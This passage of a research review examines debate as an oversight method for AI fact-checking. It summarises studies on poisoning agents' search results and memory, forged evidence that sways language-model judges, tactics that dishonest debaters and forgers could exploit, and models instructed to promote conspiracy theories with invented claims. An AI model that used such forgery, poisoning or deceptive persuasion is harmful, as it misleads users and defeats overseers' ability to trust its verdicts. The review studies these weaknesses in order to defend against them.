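The cases described in detail suggest that debate helps most when a model has misread the evidence. One claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. A model working alone found some pages that gave 27 October and concluded that the evidence conflicted. In the debate, the negative side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties. This made it easy for the moderator to see that the two dates belonged to different events, so it didn't have to decide whether any page was wrong.

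Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, also use adversarial debate, but give each side only the articles that support it. Their system retrieves ten articles about a health claim, and GPT-4o decides whether each supports or refutes the claim. It also gives each article a weight from 0 to 6, according to how many features of a scientific paper it has, such as an experimental set-up or a statement of limitations. The system then calculates:

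agreement score = (supporting weight − refuting weight) / total weight

If the score is at least 0.7 in either direction, which means one side has at least 85% of the weight, that side wins without a debate. Otherwise, two agents with the same number of articles debate before a judge for up to five rounds.

Giving each side the same number of articles hides how many support the claim. If eight of ten equally weighted articles support it, the score is 0.6, and the debate uses two articles on each side. Even so, adding the debate stage raised F1 (a measure of accuracy out of 100 that allows for unequal numbers of true and false claims) from 74.3 to 82.4 on everyday health claims and from 78.3 to 81.4 on consumer health questions. It lowered F1 from 85.5 to 83.1 on expert-written biomedical claims. Chen and colleagues report the best of three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

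Of the systems covered here, this system comes closest to measuring the truth advantage, because each debate has only two possible verdicts and one side is always right. The results suggest that the articles' content can favour the truth in ways that counting them doesn't capture. They don't show how much a judge favours an honest debater over a dishonest one, because debate was compared with counting articles rather than with consultancy.

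### Searching again during the debate

In both adversarial systems, the search ends before the debate begins, so a debater can't look for evidence such as a failed replication of a study its opponent cites. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets its agents search again in every round. One agent searches a Wikipedia index and the other searches the live web. Each reads three passages and answers, then sees the other's answer and may rewrite its query before the next round. The protocol is cooperative, because the instructions tell both agents to reach a consensus on an accurate answer. A judge steps in only if they haven't agreed after three rounds.

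With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD answered an average of 71.0% of questions correctly across four fact-checking datasets. MADKE, an earlier system that retrieves evidence once before the discussion, scored 68.0%, and MAD, which retrieves nothing, scored 52.9%. Jeong and colleagues used only 200 questions from each dataset, and the 95% confidence interval for Tool-MAD on AVeriTeC runs from 56% to 69%, so its lead over MADKE is uncertain.

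Giving the two agents different search tools mattered more than having them search repeatedly. Pairs that both searched Wikipedia, or both searched the web, scored 5.5 to 11 points lower than a pair with one of each. Agents with the same tool probably find many of the same pages. Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points, or five questions out of 200. Two of the four datasets consist of claims derived from Wikipedia, so on those the agent searching Wikipedia had access to something close to the single text that settles a hidden-text debate.

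Tool-MAD also checks each answer for "faithfulness", the share of its statements that the retrieved passages support, and continues the discussion if the share is below 0.7. A second score checks that the answer addresses the question. Using both scores raised accuracy by 4.5 points on one dataset, but an agent that accurately repeats a false page still gets a perfect faithfulness score, just as an exact quotation from a false page passes a string match.

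### Debate against a simple vote

These systems usually beat a single model, but that might be only because they use three agents instead of one. Suppose each agent is right 85% of the time normally and 20% of the time after reading a misleading passage. If three agents answer independently and take a majority vote, the group will be right 94% of the time when none has read the passage, 77% when one has, and 31% when two have. A group with one misled member can therefore look robust even if the agents never discuss their answers.

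Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared debate with this kind of vote. In the debates, they gave a false passage to one, two or all three of the cooperating agents. For the vote, they took the majority answer from three copies of the same model that answered separately, and gave the passage to the same number of copies. They tested three open models on commonsense puzzles, moral judgements and factual questions.

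When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral judgements it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the agents voted at the end. The misinformed agent persuaded some of its peers, who would have outvoted it in a plain vote. Debate beat the vote only when most of the agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points if they voted at the end and up to 29 if the last speaker's answer decided the result. Even then, debate with Llama-3.3 did worse than the vote on the commonsense puzzles. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 5,000 for the vote.

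Becker and colleagues found that when an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt the false answer than the answer of any other agent it disagreed with. But misinformed agents disagreed more often, so they had more chances to persuade others. The group adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

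One result hints at an advantage for truth. On the commonsense puzzles, one agent with a true passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the improvement that three did, but one agent with a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the damage that three did. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model didn't show it there. The difference probably arises because the models could often answer the questions from memory, so true passages agreed with what the other agents already believed. They might not know the answer to a disputed question about recent events.

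The passages were also probably harder to resist than most misinformation, because a language model wrote them and the debates used only those that two other models had confirmed as misleading. The agents received no hint that a passage might be false. Adding one sentence to warn them that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage, and didn't significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote didn't help.

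### How little misinformation it takes

An agent searching the web finds misinformation among many other pages, instead of receiving it from an experimenter, and is misled only if it believes what it finds. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied this in deep-research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report. These agents have no opponent, so the study doesn't directly measure the truth advantage, but it does show how easily an agent can be misled before anyone argues with it.

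For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers had a model invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it. They inserted these documents into the agents' search results instead of publishing them online. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Across six combinations of software and model, no reports were misled without the false documents. With one false document, 54.7% were misled, compared with 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five, so further documents added little.

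A document's position in the search results hardly mattered: 66.2% of reports adopted the false documents' conclusion when those documents were at the top of the list, and 64.5% did when they were at the bottom. Presentation mattered much more. Agents adopted 61.0% of conclusions from documents written like scientific papers and 37.5% from those written like social-media posts. They also adopted more conclusions when the institution appeared to have high authority (61.0%) than when it appeared to have low authority (46.2%). Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, was more sensitive to authority, with 54% for high and 8% for low. The weights that Chen and colleagues give to articles with the features of a scientific paper could therefore favour a well-made forgery.

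Timing had the largest effect. The agents adopted 40.5% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared in the first search, but 85.5% when they appeared just before the final writing. Later searches probably gave the agents a chance to find something that displaced the false page. An opponent who keeps searching might therefore help, although Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

But an opponent might not find a page that contradicts the falsehood. In one task, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a new setting that solves a known problem in simulations of catalysts. Few people write pages to say that a setting doesn't exist, so the opponent would have to argue that it doesn't exist because it isn't in the program's manual.

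Models can often recognise these documents when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web access had all classified as misleading, yet agents running on some of the same models still adopted their conclusions. One defence was to tell the agent to verify important claims, and another was to have a second agent check the finished report. In one of the two software frameworks, adoption was 60% to 76% without a defence, 37% to 57% with the instruction, 20% to 58% with the checker, and 15% to 62% with both, depending on the model. The checker searched the same contaminated pool, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

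### Passing a contradiction on to the debaters

Even if a search finds both a true claim and a false one, software may discard one before any agent sees it. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested whether software should do this. (They are not the team behind the 2024 hidden-text experiments.) Their system, DebateGraph, gives three agents a shared memory of facts, mostly extracted from long conversations. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ana, lives in, Lisbon". The agents discuss a question for two rounds, and a judge writes the answer. No agent argues for an assigned side, so this too is closer to cooperative debate.

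For each of 122 questions, the researchers planted a false fact with the same subject and relation as the true one but a different object of the same type. They dated it 30 days after the true one and attributed it to a different writer. In one version of the system, the memory ranked the competing facts and passed on only the top one. In the other, it passed on all of them, along with each fact's writer, trust score and amount of supporting evidence.

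Passing along the contradiction raised the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456. The planted fact succeeded on 7 of the 122 questions, down from 22. The two versions cost about the same to run.

These figures depend on how many facts the system retrieved. Khan, Khalid and colleagues had planned to retrieve at most 40 per question, but at that limit only 12 of 51 planted contradictions reached the stage where the two versions differed. The gain on the poisoned questions was 0.084, and the fall in successful poisonings, from 5 to 3, could easily have been chance. The larger figures come from a limit of 200, which they adopted after discovering the problem. They report both sets of results, and their reason for raising the limit is convincing, since agents can't debate a contradiction that the search didn't return.

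The version that passed on one fact was also a weak baseline, because it preferred newer facts and the researchers had given the lies newer dates. A memory with a better rule for choosing between facts would presumably lose by less. The effect was smaller on a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, where F1 rose by 0.111 on questions for which the agents received a contradiction. All the experiments used one model. Putting the entire conversation into the prompt gave more accurate answers than any form of retrieval, at about 13 times the cost. Still, it seems reasonable to let the agents choose between two conflicting claims, since they can compare the claims' dates and writers, rather than rely on a fixed rule that a forger can exploit.

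Khan, Khalid and colleagues also tried to keep false facts out of the memory with an automatic check. It scored each new fact partly on groundedness, meaning whether the fact's subject and object were already in the memory, and rejected facts that scored too low. The original version rejected none of the 122 planted lies, and a version with three repairs rejected three.

The check failed because a forger can build a lie from things already in the memory. Suppose Ana says she has moved to Lisbon, which nobody in the conversation has mentioned before, and a friend of hers once mentioned Madrid. Ana's true statement scores low because Lisbon is new to the memory. A forged statement that she has moved to Madrid scores higher because the memory already contains both Ana and Madrid. In the experiment, the objects of the planted facts were always in the memory already, compared with only 53% of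 the objects of the true facts, so the check rated lies above true facts that introduced something new.

The check applied one threshold to everything, though comparing each new fact with the existing fact about the same subject and relation would have been more useful. It rejected only three lies, and 123 times it marked an older fact as out of date when a newer one contradicted it. When the system could retrieve up to 200 facts, turning the check on lowered F1 by 0.075 and raised the number of successful poisonings from 7 to 9.

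A forged web page can exploit the same weakness. The false documents about Gaussian 23 cited a review in *Nature Catalysis*, a real journal, and named a research centre at MIT. A good deal of their content would pass a check for consistency with what a model already knows.

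## How language-model judges weigh sources and use partial checks

A forged page that cites a real journal may get past every filter and reach the judge, which must then decide how much to trust it. Language models learn how to weigh evidence in training, and what they learn may be nothing like calculating likelihood ratios. Researchers study this by changing one feature of a page at a time and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

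### Relevance counted for more than references

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages. They had GPT-4 write yes/no questions on contentious subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on each side and cut each page down to the passage that best matched the question. The LLaMA-2 version of the resulting dataset, ConflictingQA, had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

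In each trial, a model read one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and answered the question using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. Each passage appeared with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

For every model except GPT-4, four of the five tested, passages that closely matched the question in meaning won more often. Readability made no difference. The researchers also had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it, but adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

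That opening sentence is as likely to appear on a false page as on a true one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should have had no effect. A debater could exploit the same weakness by quoting whichever page's wording is closest to the question, even if a better source makes the point in other words.

Wan, Wallace and Klein left out web addresses and dates, so the models couldn't use a passage's publisher as evidence. The omission also made some conflicts look worse than they were. On whether Florida panthers are close to extinction, one passage described falling numbers and another a recent recovery, a disagreement that publication dates might have explained. All five models are now obsolete. Newer ones may give more weight to scientific style, as the deep-research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested seemed to, but this would hardly be an improvement if a forger can imitate the style.

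### Who says it, and how many times

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of a source's identity, which the earlier experiment left out. They used 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and invented both the facts and the sources so that the models could not rely on memory or on a real newspaper's reputation.

A typical prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, identical except for one detail such as her nationality. One table might come from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from a social-media user called @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to say which nationality was right. Schuster and colleagues compared its answer with the one it gave when neither table had a source:

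source preference = p(A, with sources) − p(A, without sources)

Here p(A) is the probability the model gives to the detail in table A. A positive result means the model gives A's source more weight than B's. The result is averaged over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

The models ranked sources in largely the same way. They gave most weight to governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both types of individual. All 13 gave more weight to a table with any source than to one without, and they gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

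These are reasonable starting assumptions, but they don't show that the models judge sources well. The facts were invented, so neither table was true, and the experiment could measure how much weight the models gave each source but not whether the source deserved it. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that an individual is sometimes more credible than the official account.

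The order of preference was also fragile. The researchers set one government table against a social-media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| Social-media side | Average shift from the original preference, in percentage points | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming two users as its sources | 6.2 | Government |
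| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded to how many times the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many users made the claim. A judge that counted sources would treat the first two cases alike, because two users make the same claim in both, and would ignore the repetition in the third, where only one user makes it. People are also more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

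This makes the problem of the copied press release worse. If a judge mistakes five copies for five independent reports, an opponent could correct the error by showing where the articles came from. But these models preferred the repeated claim even when both tables named the same user. A debater could repeat its best quotation in every round, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test debates, so it is unclear whether repetition across speeches has as much effect as two identical tables in one prompt.

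Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore tried retraining one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original and trained a second copy to imitate the answers the original gave when nothing was repeated:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, new copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, new copy with repetition)

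D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In both terms, the original's input contains each table only once. The first term keeps the new copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's, and the second penalises the new copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in comparisons between a government source and an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the correction carried over to new kinds of source.

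The correction is promising, but it has worked only on one small model and with exact duplicates. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked as well in their setting. But journalists usually reword a press release, and software can't safely delete every page that resembles another, since two independent tests may reach the same result. The correction also preserves the original model's preferences, including any that were wrong.

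### Evidence written to deceive

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, gave models false claims and fabricated evidence for them. Their test set, MISBELIEF, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight fields, including health and sport. Some claims plainly contradict the facts, while others stay close to the original article but distort its conclusion. A language model wrote the evidence and revised it over several rounds to make it more plausible. The researchers asked seven models (counting one twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) to rate each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

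The revised evidence raised the models' belief in the false claims by 93.0% on average. This is the relative rise in their scores on a scale that starts at 1, not the share of claims on which they changed their minds. GPT-5's belief in the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, from doubt to fairly firm belief. Its belief in the most blatant ones rose from 1.19 to 2.86, just below the middle of the scale.

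Unrevised evidence had little effect, and even lowered GPT-5's belief in the subtlest claims to 1.72. A single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%. Similarly, a single false document caused most of the harm in the deep-research experiment.

Reasoning seemed to make Qwen-turbo easier to mislead. Without evidence, it gave the subtlest claims about the same score with or without reasoning. With the revised evidence, it scored them 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on whatever premises they receive and check whether these are consistent, not whether they are true. That is plausible, but the comparison involves only one model.

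Even a good judge might have been swayed by this evidence. Human experts found 89.5% of it credible. If fabrication is rare, a reader who can't tell fabricated reports from real ones should become more confident in a claim when several reports support it. But a debate judge knows that an interested party chose the evidence, and so should be swayed much less. The models in this experiment had no such warning and heard no opponent, much like a judge in a consultancy where the consultant is always wrong.

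One remedy was to have another model read the evidence first and add a note on what it seemed designed to make the reader believe. The best version reduced belief by 31.8% on average, but it used GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence. With Qwen2.5-72B instead, the reduction was 11.0%.

Every claim in MISBELIEF is false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would also have scored well. GPT-5 could recognise about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but honest evidence also supports its claim, so this does not distinguish the two. To help a debate judge, a warning would have to lower belief in the false side's evidence more than in the true side's.

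### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

Sometimes the evidence does not justify choosing a side. The fact-checking collection AVeriTeC allows for this with verdicts for conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence. The small untrained moderator of He and colleagues overused the conflicting-evidence verdict, but Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found that several more capable models underuse it.

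Xu took 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting or cherry-picked and gave each judge the fact-checkers' own evidence, so no judge could miss one side because a search had failed to find it. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models labeled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

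The panel chose a side on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Four newer models, each working alone, did so more often, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told them not to turn a mixed case into a refutation, and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced this prompt with a neutral one that explained each verdict in a few words, the models chose a side on around 60% of the claims.

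| Judge | Chose a side, detailed prompt | Chose a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

Two of the models often chose a side even when they could identify the conflict in the evidence. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, these two models reported a conflict at most 12% of the time. Xu drew no conclusion about the other two models because they failed a test of whether the question worked on them.

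The reluctance also appears when evidence is lacking rather than conflicting. On 35 claims labelled as having too little evidence, the panel chose a side 17% of the time. This may be because developers train and test models in ways that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty, a possibility Xu mentions but doesn't test.

Several obvious remedies did not work well. Requiring high confidence before the panel could choose a side helped little, because the panel was at least 85% confident in 24 of the 28 cases. Majority voting hid the conflict in nearly half of the cases, where two of the three models outvoted one that had declined to choose a side. Listing the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four newer models, but it also raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims from 9% to 20%.

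All of these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may be unreliable for this verdict. Xu began an independent audit in which two people reviewed 20 claims. One person judged three claims to be conflicting and the other judged two, but none of the claims they chose were the same. "Refuted" is also a defensible verdict on the face-mask claim. The labels matter less to the finding about GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, because there the models disagreed with their own reading of the evidence.

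Most debates give the judge only two answers, so the closest it can come to a "conflicting" verdict is a probability near 50%. That was the best response when two advocates each quoted five pages out of a hundred. A judge with the habits Xu describes would probably be too confident in one side, so hearing from an opponent would improve its calibration less than it is supposed to.

### A judge with a few questions to ask

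A judge who can't settle a dispute by reading the arguments might do better by checking some of the claims. In hidden-text debates, a program can easily check every marked quotation. On the web, a judge may have time to check only a few claims and has to choose which. In an experiment that a researcher described in a 2026 forum post, a few checks were no better than none.

The researcher used a language model to write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, each a continent with several states and its own political history. The debates covered 106 questions about these worlds, each of which required the debaters to combine several facts and left some room for argument. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival's. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because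 the Compact was forced to develop iron smelting while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that the blockade had weakened it, because the Compact lost its tin supply and had to adopt an inferior substitute at great expense.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the debate but not the description. Before deciding, it could ask an oracle a fixed number of questions. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge could ask only whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if it did, "no" if the description contradicted the assertion, and "not addressed" if the description didn't mention it.

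Each question was debated three times, which gave 318 debates for each judge at each query allowance up to five. The researcher also allowed the 70B judge 20 queries per debate in 39 debates, but that many wouldn't fit in the 8B judge's prompt. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
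| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

Two queries raised the 70B judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 30, too large a difference to put down to chance. The 8B judge also did worse with queries than without, although with one query it got only nine more debates wrong, which could easily be chance.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One was the oracle denying something that was true or nearly true, which led to about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid, but not whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge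 lost confidence in the honest debater.

A better judge would have allowed for the oracle's mistakes. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of the honest debater's answer, which is right exactly when the claim being checked is true, and the oracle denies 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A denial then divides the odds by 9, from 19 to 1 down to about 2 to 1, so the judge should still be 68% sure of the honest answer. A judge who treats the oracle as infallible will instead reverse a correct verdict because of one careless phrase. Most real claims matter less than this to the final answer, so a denial should usually have less effect.

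About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors came instead from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the rest of the dishonest case. In the blockade debate, for instance, a judge might ask whether the Compact had lost its supply of tin. Both debaters could accept that it had, and the correct answer depends on it, because the shortage led to iron smelting. The confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the verdict unchanged. A dishonest debater who knows that the judge can make only one or two checks could fill its speeches with such statements.

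The number of queries may matter because a single misleading reply has less influence when it is one of 20. This would explain why the 70B judge's error rate rose and then fell, but the evidence for the fall is weak. If the true error rate at 20 queries were still 5.3%, the judge would make no errors in 39 debates about 12% of the time.

The 70B judge also had little room to improve, because it was right in 312 of the 318 debates without queries. Checking could correct at most six verdicts but could make hundreds of correct ones wrong. This accuracy is surprising for a judge that knew nothing about the worlds. The honest debater may have had better arguments, or the correct answers may have sounded more convincing because they contained more specific details. A run in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers would have helped separate these explanations.

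All of this comes from one forum post about small models, well behind the best of 2026, and an oracle that didn't follow its instructions reliably. The researcher sees the false denials more as a flaw in the experiment than as a deep problem with debate, and notes that the stronger judge was much less likely to be swayed by irrelevant truths. But a judge's checks on the web would probably be less accurate than this oracle's. The oracle had one short text that settled every question, whereas a judge who looks up a claim about dishwashers will find another page that may be wrong.

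### Checking what a critic says

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of judges who check things for themselves. The experiments used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, logic puzzles in which the solver must work out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to each problem and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to quote from.

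They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for the answer it believes, with no critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because nobody has to defend an answer the experimenter knows is wrong. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had read. The table gives the change in F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions.

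| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

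The critic helped in three of the five pairings. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. In these three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy, mostly without rejecting more right ones. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

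Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help. The critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates.

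Since the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more or whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The advice to verify claims seems to conflict with the fictional-worlds experiment, in which judges did worse when they checked. The difference probably lies in what the judges could check. If a critic claims that a program gives the wrong output on a particular input, the judge can check by tracing the program, and one genuine counterexample proves the program wrong. In the fictional-worlds experiment, judges relied on an unreliable oracle and often asked about details that didn't determine the answer.

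A debate about dishwashers is closer to the fictional worlds. The judge can't work out the water consumption from the transcript, and few single claims would decide the question. Letting the opponent choose which claim to check might still help. A judge picking from six speeches can easily choose an irrelevant claim, but a debater gains most by choosing one that is both false and essential to the other side's case. Debaters didn't have that choice in any of these experiments.

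## Whether true claims persuade better when evidence can be selected or invented

Language-model judges can mistake relevance, repetition or a scientific style for reliability. Human judges might do better if people find true claims more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out the arguments for and against this idea in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

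The argument for a truth advantage is that people are less gullible than most of us assume, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones do. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Now that a language model can write arguments with almost no effort, the quality of the evidence should decide the outcome, which favours the truthful side. The rival view is that statements only need to look like facts to persuade. A listener can't check them in the middle of a conversation, so a persuader who produces plenty of them will do well whether or not they are true. A liar might even do better, because an honest persuader is limited to the evidence that exists.

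If true claims are more persuasive on their own, a debate only has to strengthen truth's existing advantage. Otherwise, the whole advantage has to come from the opponent and whatever the judge can check. In most of the relevant experiments, a single persuader argues for an assigned answer, as in consultancy. These experiments measure the persuasive pressure that a debate must counter, but not how well an opponent would counter it.

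### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then talked to a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, typically sending it four or five messages. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

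The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could easily be chance. Standard GPT-4o produced similar results and promoted conspiracies just as readily.

Participants in the first experiment started at about 55, so they ended at about 69 after hearing the case for a theory and at about 43 after the case against. If we treat these ratings as probabilities and the theories as false, p(false) is 0.69 and p(true) is 0.57. The Brier version of the agent score difference is then about −0.23, so the model would have scored better by lying. Nearly all of this difference comes from the starting point, because participants already leaned slightly towards theories they had chosen themselves, and the persuasion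 was about equally strong in both directions.

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for, and what share of its checkable claims in favour of the theories was rated false by an automated fact-checker.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
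|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and made no significant difference to its success in arguing against them. This is the best evidence for a truth advantage in these experiments, although the researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory.

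Under the instruction, GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so by a rough calculation it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others. A little over half of the drop in the average increase, from 11.9 to 4.6 points, therefore came from weaker arguments. The rest came from conversations in which the model didn't argue its side.

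Only the first of these effects would help a judge whose debaters are willing to lie. The second resembles OpenTrust, where the judge is right because the model happens to be honest. GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, is a stronger example of the second effect. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. That is reassuring for people who use GPT-5.2, but a method of supervision also has to work with models that follow such instructions.

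Among the three more compliant models in that experiment, there is little sign that inventing more made a model more persuasive. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini and still raised belief more, although the models differ in many other ways.

Two of the results are more favourable to truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Some theories probably have a decisive rebuttal, while an invented case is more likely to leave people thinking that the theory might be true. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social-media post before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for one, that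 proportion rose by at most 9 points with any of the models. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. A judge who must defend a verdict publicly might be more careful too, but they did not test this.

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have lied to them, and talked to a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it lower than before the first conversation. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a second conversation, and most of the first conversation's effect remained. The second model acted somewhat like an opponent in a debate, but its job was easier than a debater's because it was trying to be accurate and the participants had been warned about the first model.

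### The number of claims and their accuracy

Research on political persuasion gives more support to the rival view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model and the strategy it used. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. It also shifted opinion more than storytelling and moral appeals did. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

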